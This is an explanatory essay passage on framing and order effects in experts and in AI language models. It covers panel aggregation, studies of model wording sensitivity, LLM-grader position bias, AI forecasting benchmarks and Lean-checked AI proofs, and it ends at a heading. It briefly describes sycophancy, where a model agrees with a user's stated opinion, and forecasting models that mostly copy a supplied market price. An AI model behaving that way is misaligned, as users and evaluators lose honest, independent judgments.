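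Randomising the order of cases or evidence stops order effects from always falling on the same people, although experts remain as susceptible to them as before. If a court always heard burglaries after murders, every burglar might benefit from the contrast. In a random order, only some would. This is fairer over many cases, but a single defendant's sentence would still depend partly on luck.

Randomising the order also improves accuracy when several people judge the same case. Suppose one order puts a physician's estimate 4.1 points above the midpoint and the other puts it 4.1 points below. If 16 physicians each receive an order at random, this effect typically shifts their average by 4.1/√16, or about 1 point. Giving each order to exactly eight physicians would remove this error, provided the average effect is the same size in both groups.

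A third procedure is to withhold irrelevant information, since experts can't be influenced by what they never receive. This is the reasoning behind the rule that forensic examiners should see only what they need to analyse the physical evidence. Withholding information can also prevent some order effects, because someone who judges only the lever case cannot be influenced by the stranger case. But it can't remove framing entirely, because every question needs some wording. Somebody must also decide what counts as irrelevant, which forensic pathologists could not agree on in the case of the dead child. A compromise is to have the examiner record a conclusion from the restricted file, then read the rest and record any change, so that a reviewer can see how the extra information affected the conclusion.

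### Why a panel with one frame fails

Courts, hospitals and journals often rely on several judges instead of one. This works well when the judges' mistakes are independent, because errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other. If the judges have all read the same misleading description, their mistakes will tend to be in the same direction.

Suppose that 45 per cent of experts would answer a yes-or-no question correctly under either wording, 15 per cent would answer it wrongly under either, and 40 per cent would give whichever answer the wording favours. Then 85 per cent of experts are right when the wording favours the correct answer, but only 45 per cent when it favours the wrong one. The table shows the chance that a majority of a randomly chosen panel is right.

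| Size of panel | All see the misleading wording | All see one wording, chosen by a coin toss | A separate coin toss for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 69% | 76% |
| 25 | 31% | 65% | 94% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 99.9% |

When everyone sees the misleading wording, most experts answer wrongly, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. If one coin toss decides the wording for everyone, a very large panel is right little more than half the time. If a separate toss decides each member's wording, a very large panel is almost always right, even though the experts are just as susceptible to the wording as before. A unanimous or near-unanimous verdict is therefore weak evidence when all the experts worked from the same summary.

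Separate wordings do not solve the problem if most experts are wrong under both, and they do not remove other sources of shared error, such as a common textbook. In *General practitioners' reasoning*, 11 doctors diagnosed heart failure in the same patient, whose heart was healthy. The paper gives no sign that framing misled them, but asking more doctors like them would probably have produced the same wrong majority.

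Experts' judgements tend to be highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and suggests that consulting many experts often brings little benefit. Some of this agreement must come from experts being right, since two perfect judges would agree completely. The value of a panel is limited by the correlation between its members' errors. If that correlation is r, the average of n equally accurate judges is as accurate as the average of 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) independent ones. If r were 0.76, ten judges would be worth about 1.3 independent ones, and adding more would barely help. But without the right answers, nobody can tell how much of the experts' agreement consists of shared mistakes.

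### Giving coherent judges more weight

A simple average gives careful and careless judges equal weight. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, improve group forecasts by measuring each person's contribution to the group's performance and relying on those who contribute positively. This requires a record of past results, but judges can be weighted by their coherence without one.

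Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that a bill will pass and, some questions later, the chance that it will fail. The first two answer 60 and 40 per cent, and 65 and 35 per cent. The third answers 20 and 40 per cent, which is incoherent because the two chances should add up to 100 per cent. The simple average of the three estimates that the bill will pass is about 48 per cent. If the third forecaster counts only a quarter as much as the others, the average becomes (60 + 65 + 0.25 × 20) / 2.25, or about 58 per cent. We can calculate these weights without knowing what happened to the bill, but they improve the forecast only if incoherent forecasters also tend to be less accurate.

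People whose judgements are more coherent do seem to be more accurate, at least enough for weighting by coherence to work. Mellers and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2008 and 2013, as showing that it can make group forecasts over 30 per cent more accurate than a simple average. This is surprising, because most research on individuals has found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy. The weights may help a group even without ranking everybody correctly, because they reduce the influence of people who misunderstood the questions or answered carelessly.

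The evidence that more coherent judges are more accurate comes from forecasts that researchers could eventually score. A hospital ethics committee could give more weight to its most coherent members, but it would have to assume that coherence goes with accuracy in ethics too. A coherence test would also miss the effect of a misleading description that everyone has read, unless it asked the same question in different words. Even then, a committee that used only this test would give more weight to Ben, who never changes his answer, than to Anna, who sometimes does but is right far more often.

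## Framing and order effects in AI systems

Language models show framing and order effects too. A change of wording may alter almost none of a model's answers or nearly all of them, depending on the model and the task. Models that work through a problem before answering tend to be more consistent, but even the newest ones sometimes get one version of an easy question right and another wrong.

### Why wording and order affect a model's answers

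A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software then picks one. Changing the wording or order of a question changes the text, so it usually changes the probabilities even if the meaning stays the same. The answers will match only if the model has learned to treat the two versions alike. In a conversation, the text so far includes the model's own earlier answers, so they can influence later ones.

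A single word in the prompt can change a model's answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave 300 pairs of simple sums to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models). One pair, for example, was about how long two people spend on home maintenance, and the models had to answer whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. When the prompt contained the word "more", most models were more likely to give "more" as a wrong answer, and the words "less" and "equal" had similar effects. The models rarely chose "equal" by mistake under neutral wording, but when the prompt contained that word, they chose it in up to 94 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

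Some of these prompts added a remark, such as that one person often spends more. Such remarks add information but don't justify the mistakes, because the sums alone determine the answer. The models made fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning freely before answering. Today's best models rarely get sums like these wrong, but the experiment shows how a word can influence an answer without changing the facts.

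### Framing and agreement with the user

A user might write, "I think this mole is harmless. Is it?" If the model says yes because the user has expressed an opinion, researchers call this sycophancy. It differs from a framing effect because a question with an opinion attached isn't equivalent to the same question without one. A pure test of framing uses equivalent wordings that express no opinion, such as "an 80 per cent chance of success" and "a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding". A model that was no longer sycophantic might therefore still give different advice depending on whether a question used survival rates or death rates.

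Many real questions suggest an answer without quite stating a belief, such as "This is a consumer dispute, right?" Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *Framing QA*. Their test set, FramingQA, contains 54,756 questions based on 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts. The test versions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Others name a wrong category, such as consumer law, or begin with a detail from the case that makes one category look more plausible. The correct reply is sometimes yes and sometimes no, so a model can't do well by agreeing with everything.

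Kim and colleagues tested nine open models, which anyone can download. The table gives the models' results on multiple-choice questions. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

| Model | Average accuracy | Cases right under every wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 5% |
| Mistral 24B | 60% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 1% |
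| Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58% | 14% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 54% | 13% |
| Phi-4 14B | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 31% |

On yes-or-no questions the models averaged 52 to 61 per cent, and none of them answered every version of even one case correctly.

The right-hand column is a strict measure, because a model failed a multiple-choice case if it got any of the case's roughly 33 versions wrong. A model that was right 60 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random would almost never get all 33 versions right. Phi-4 did so in 35 per cent of cases, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in the others, where its accuracy averaged about 38 per cent. Users of Phi-4 would therefore get dependable answers on some cases and very unreliable ones on the rest.

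The direction of the errors is better evidence of framing. The models answered 55 to 62 per cent of neutral questions correctly, compared with 70 to 90 per cent when the question named the correct answer and 48 to 62 per cent when it named a wrong one. Even on the versions without an added detail, the models got only 5 to 46 per cent of cases right under every wording. The versions with an added detail are arguably not equivalent to the others, since they draw attention to part of the evidence.

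Larger models generally did better on misleading questions than smaller ones from the same family. But all nine models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and Kim and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models on these questions.

### The order of questions and options

Order effects have also appeared in commercial models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on a problem psychologists had given people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions.

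The order affected the final estimates of both models and, to a lesser degree, of people. Vitali and Banaji measured this on a scale where 0 means no difference between the orders and 1 means every answer in one order was higher than every answer in the other. The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

These figures make the effect on Claude look bigger than it was. In all 210 conversations that began with the shares, Claude's final estimate was 100 per cent, and in the other order its median estimate was 95 per cent. A shift of about five points produced a high score because the answers hardly varied within each order. Asking for the shares first may have improved Claude's reasoning. Claude nearly always estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, and if no nurse does, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor.

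In two other experiments, the models showed order effects but people did not. One experiment replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and asking for the shares first again changed the models' estimates. In the other, the models rated someone who had judged that a man was more likely than a woman to be a firefighter, for example. Their ratings depended on whether the scenario mentioned the man or the woman first.

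The order of answer options can matter too, but not in every model. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models' survey answers with people's. Reversing the options in a question about attention to politics changed the share of people choosing a given answer by 4.4 percentage points. The change was less than one point for three of the models and 10.6 points for Mistral.

A tendency to favour an answer for its position does particular harm when a language model acts as a grader. Developers often have one model compare two answers and pick the better one, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the grader chooses the first answer in 20 per cent of pairs regardless of content and splits the other 80 per cent evenly. A developer who always lists their own system first will then see it win 60 per cent of the comparisons.

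### Reasoning models

Other results are much more encouraging. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, varying the order of the gambles and whether the wording described gains or losses. The models fell into two groups. Order and wording had little effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both strongly affected conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gain-loss wording influenced these models considerably more than it did people. A conversational model whose choice between gambles depends on which comes first may well have the same fault when it is used as a grader.

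Ge and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning, because open models changed groups after such training. This makes sense for gambles, since a 70 per cent chance of $100 is worth $70 on average however one describes it, and the description won't sway a model that calculates the averages and picks the larger. The reasoning models chose much this way, which makes them consistent. But it isn't the only sensible way to choose, because a person may reasonably accept a lower average to avoid a risk. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

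Most decisions people want advice on can't be settled by calculation. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, such as whether to adopt a treatment. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success and another gave the chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Across all seven, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of comparisons.

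| Model | Recommendations that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22% |

The advice reversed directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent of comparisons. In 92 per cent of the changes, it went from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the wording mentioned failure. Such a shift towards more discouraging advice could still decide whether a hesitant patient accepts a treatment.

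Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that Ge and colleagues found nearly insensitive to wording, yet a third of its recommendations changed in Zhang and colleagues' study. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios mostly don't specify how much the person values each outcome, so the model has no average payoff to calculate. They also offer an "uncertain" option, so a slight push can change the answer, whereas changing a choice between two gambles may take a stronger one. The result also depends on the exact test, as only 14 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendations changed in a smaller follow-up with more conversational prompts.

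### Consistency in the newest models

The framing experiments mostly used models that their makers have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for consistency more broadly. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in names, layout or the order of clauses.

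The five best models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. They answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 86 per cent when a model got credit for a family of four questions only if it answered each one correctly four times.

An average of 86 per cent is better than it may seem, because all 16 answers in a family must be right. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time and made its mistakes independently would achieve this in only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 per cent, of families. The models' mistakes instead cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and about half from questions that it sometimes got right.

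This test measured more than framing, because some changes within a family also change the correct answer, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. Still, the results show that a model's failures can be narrow. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but seldom failed the other three, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic.

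More reasoning made the models more consistent, but mainly on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it answered perfectly from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual tasks.

### Models that recognise the experiment

Psychology textbooks and papers describe the disease problem and its usual result, and models are probably trained on many of them. A model may therefore reproduce the human pattern because its training text included descriptions of the experiment. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise.

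In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate recognition from ordinary framing in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the psychological effect being studied, while others presented the same problem as a routine task. Bose also compared the textbook disease problem with an invented one about logistics failures. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the certain option under gain wording than under loss wording.

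| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

Tversky and Kahneman's students showed a gap of 50 points, so naming the experiment made the model look more human. If the model had recalled the published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the invented one. It may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and behaved accordingly, or the name may have worked as an instruction. Giving the model the wrong name for an experiment would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried this. The results come from one model and one problem of each kind.

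When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the certain option almost every time under either wording, which left little room for a framing effect to appear. The gap of 2 points therefore doesn't establish that the model is immune to framing in that condition, and a less one-sided choice might have revealed an effect. The results also depended on other parts of the prompt. When the prompt named the experiment, adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the effect on both problems.

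A model's recognition of a test problem could also hide a framing effect. The model might treat the two versions of the disease problem alike because it has learned that this is the right response, yet still be swayed by the wording of an unfamiliar medical question. Tests that use new scenarios and avoid psychological vocabulary are therefore a better guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use.

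### How to test a model for flips

Because a model can answer each version of a question without any record of the other, investigators can count its flips directly. A sound test has four steps:

1. Write two versions of a question and check that they are equivalent.
2. Ask each version in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off and the answer options in random order.
3. Ask each version many times, and compare the changes between versions with the changes between identical repeats.
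4. Repeat the test with other topics and phrasings.

Checking that two prompts are equivalent is harder than it looks. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote between A and B. In one prompt, the rules were roughly that everyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. In the other, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first prompt and 68.8 per cent with the second. The rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent for Mistral models, but only from 25 to 35 per cent for DeepSeek models.

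The two prompts give the same outcome for every possible vote, except an exact tie, which the second prompt doesn't cover. But how dangerous it is to choose B depends on how others vote, and a voter may assume that everyone has read the same wording. If the second prompt makes B more appealing to everyone, B also becomes safer, so part of the change may be reasonable. The models had to reply with a single letter, so we can't tell from their answers how much of it is.

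Each prompt needs to be repeated because language models often pick tokens partly at random. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation in three of their seven models. Recommendations differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons between identical prompts and 34.3 per cent of those between the two wordings. Random variation can therefore explain only a small part of the differences between wordings.

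Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't measure how far the wording shifts a model's answers, however. Suppose a model says yes with probability p to version A and probability q to version B. One answer to each version will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same version will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for A and 2q(1 − q) for B. Subtracting the average of these two rates from the first gives

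excess disagreement = (p − q)²

If the chance of a yes is 90 per cent under the original wording (p) and 60 per cent under the new wording (q), answers to the two versions disagree 42 per cent of the time. Two answers to the same version disagree 33 per cent of the time on average. The difference is only 9 points, although the new wording has made a yes 30 points less likely. It is better to ask each version many times and estimate p and q directly. Even 30 answers to one version can leave a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so investigators usually have to combine results from several scenarios.

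The fourth step guards against conclusions that depend on one particular wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used two rewordings of each scenario that kept the gain or loss frame and all the numbers. When the models had no further information, the size of the framing effect differed between these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

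A model that passes a test with rewordings may still be incoherent in other ways. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93 per cent of the time, more often than people did. But it contradicted itself on about 21 per cent of pairs of opposite statements about personality.

### Stating both probabilities

The most effective correction in Zhang and colleagues' study was to give the model both probabilities, for example an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of failure. This reduced the share of recommendations that changed with the framing from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as when an identical prompt was repeated. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its advice on them reduced the share only to 22.8 per cent.

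The same precaution removed the framing effect in Druckman's experiment on people. Software can easily add the missing probability before the question reaches the model. But this works only for frames that have a known complement, such as an 80 per cent chance of success, which a program can restate as a 20 per cent chance of failure. A program has no such rule for a question that ends "This is a consumer dispute, right?"

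### Giving the model more information

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether models rely less on wording when they know more about the options. Six models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios, each worded both as a gain and as a loss. Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards covering details such as cost, timing and side effects. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording.

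| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 gaps with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was larger with four cards than with none. But Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as negligible only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points of zero, and only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard.

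Even the improvements may have little to do with better judgement. Most of the added details counted against the risky option, so a model could look less open to framing simply because those details led it to choose the safe option under either wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from an outbreak scenario described in terms of deaths, which closely resembles the disease problem. The models may have recognised that problem, or the mention of guaranteed deaths may have had a stronger effect than the losses in the other scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models and switched off Gemini's reasoning, so the effects they found may be larger than those users of newer systems would see.

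### Swapping the order

Developers usually address position bias in a grader by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. If the grader picks the same answer both times, the developer keeps that result. If it picks different answers, the developer can record a tie or ask a person to decide.

Suppose a grader picks the better answer in both orders for 70 per cent of pairs, the worse answer in both orders for 10 per cent, and whichever answer comes first for the remaining 20 per cent. If it saw each pair once, in random order, it would be right 80 per cent of the time. If it saw each pair in both orders, its two verdicts would agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and it would be right on 87.5 per cent of those. The developer would also know which pairs needed another look. However, using both orders doubles the number of comparisons, and it cannot detect the 10 per cent of pairs where the grader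 picks the worse answer both times, perhaps because that answer is longer or sounds more confident.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to remove the effects by training a model on several wordings of each question until its answers agree, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Zhang and colleagues cite one such method, flip-flop consistency, which Hejabi and colleagues published in 2026. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that training in mathematical reasoning can also make a model's answers more consistent as a by-product, at least for choices between gambles.

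Training a model to answer consistently can make it consistently wrong. Suppose training moves all of a model's answers towards the majority answer among five randomly chosen wordings. On yes-or-no questions where 80 per cent of wordings lead to the right answer, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. Where only 40 per cent do, it will be right about 32 per cent of the time. Training would therefore improve the model's accuracy on questions it mostly gets right and reduce it on those it mostly gets wrong. The flip rate would fall in both cases, so a developer needs some questions with known answers to check whether accuracy has improved.

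## Trusting AI systems on results: forecasts and checked proofs

In forecasting and mathematics, people can judge an AI system by its results, however much its answers depend on wording. A forecasting system builds a track record as outcomes become known. A system that writes proofs doesn't need one, because a computer program can check every step. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on the kinds of questions researchers have tested, and they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

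### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a continuing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a new round starts every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics using fixed templates. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. All the questions are about future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

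ForecastBench uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the score that the market price would have earned. If one system scores 0.12 where the market scores 0.15, and another scores 0.03 where the market scores 0.02, the second has the better raw score, but the first has the better adjusted score, −0.03 against 0.01. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers use a statistical model to estimate their difficulty from all the forecasters' results.

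The comparison includes little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had known outcomes by August 2026. Newer models have answered none of the same questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment.

### From a modest gap to likely parity

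In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The superforecasters' error was 68 per cent lower than the error from always answering 50 per cent, and GPT-4.5's was 60 per cent lower. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

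In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters', and neither was that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

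Two forecasters may still differ when a test finds no difference, especially with so few human forecasts. On market questions, Dominus calculates an average adjusted score of −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi, a gap of 0.0047. The superforecasters' margin of error is about ±0.0169. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the superforecasters would have needed about 57 × (0.0169/0.0047)², or some 740 questions, to shrink theirs to 0.0047. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

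In newer results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions, which avoids the problem of an old human sample. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
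| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges that they are now close. By then bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results are public.

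### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, so it benefits commercially if they stay ahead of AI, but its objections are specific enough to assess.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) criticises the institute for comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters in the comparison had to answer many questions in little time, with about eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in the company's ordinary work.

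These are good reasons to think ForecastBench underestimates superforecasters at their best. But the 2026 Metaculus results largely answer the complaint about the age of the human forecasts. *Not So Fast* cites the large lead of Metaculus's professionals over the bots, which they had in early 2025 but not in 2026.

The company also objects that some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record or whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Clients more often ask about new political situations with little data, and many need probabilities for several outcomes, not just yes or no. This objection is harder to answer, because parity on record temperatures is weak evidence of parity on an unfamiliar political crisis.

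### Forecasts made with the market price in view

A system can do well on ForecastBench's market questions without much forecasting ability, because the organisers show it the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated the score that pure copying would get. The table uses the Brier Index, which converts scores to a scale where always answering 50 per cent gets 50 and perfect forecasts get 100.

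| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least some used them. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were given, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was newer and slightly more accurate. Even against the older price, three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it.

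Cassi and the superforecasters probably do add something. Others had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is fair to drop the correction for them, and without it their advantages over the market are statistically significant. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is less favourable to AI. It finds that leading language models contributed almost nothing beyond the price in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters contributed much more in the one round with human forecasters.

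A copied forecast can still be accurate, which may be all a user wants, but that user could have looked up the market price, and copying well is no evidence of accuracy on questions that have no market. The score of 51.5 suggests how large the drop could be, though it comes from models without news or search tools, and the best systems would probably do much better. Copying could also hide framing effects, because the prompt contains the same price however the organisers word the question.

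### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Some forecasts cannot be checked for years, so researchers have looked for signs of accuracy they can measure immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI forecasts obey the rules of probability. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, someone can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues used this guaranteed profit as one measure of inconsistency.

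They then compared inconsistency with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
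| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability under both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The paraphrase check, which tests for framing effects, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent passes both this check and the negation check, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was a better guide. However, the study included few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks.

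When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a particular consistency check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate. Consistency checks may therefore help someone choose between forecasters, but they become less informative once developers train systems to pass them.

### Why a checked proof needs no trusted author

Mathematicians can establish that a single answer is correct without knowing how often its author is right. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the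 permitted axioms, definitions and earlier results. The same check applies whether the author is a professor or a language model that tried a thousand wrong approaches first.

Sensitivity to wording matters much less when proofs are checked. A model may find a proof under one wording of a problem and fail under another, but any proof that passes the check is valid either way. If the model offered proofs of both a claim and its opposite, a sound checker would reject at least one.

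Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most mathematicians. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. AI has made this work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of code long, in 11 days.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture implied that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists. One counterexample is enough, so people can accept the disproof without trusting OpenAI or its model.

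The Lean proof does not cover the claim, in the six papers OpenAI published with it, that infinitely many such spaces exist. It also covers only one of the papers' two disproofs of the conjecture. The other disproof builds on mathematics that Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and has started a project to write one.

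Unchecked proofs sometimes fail. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers without code, but this includes only mistakes that someone has found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

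### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

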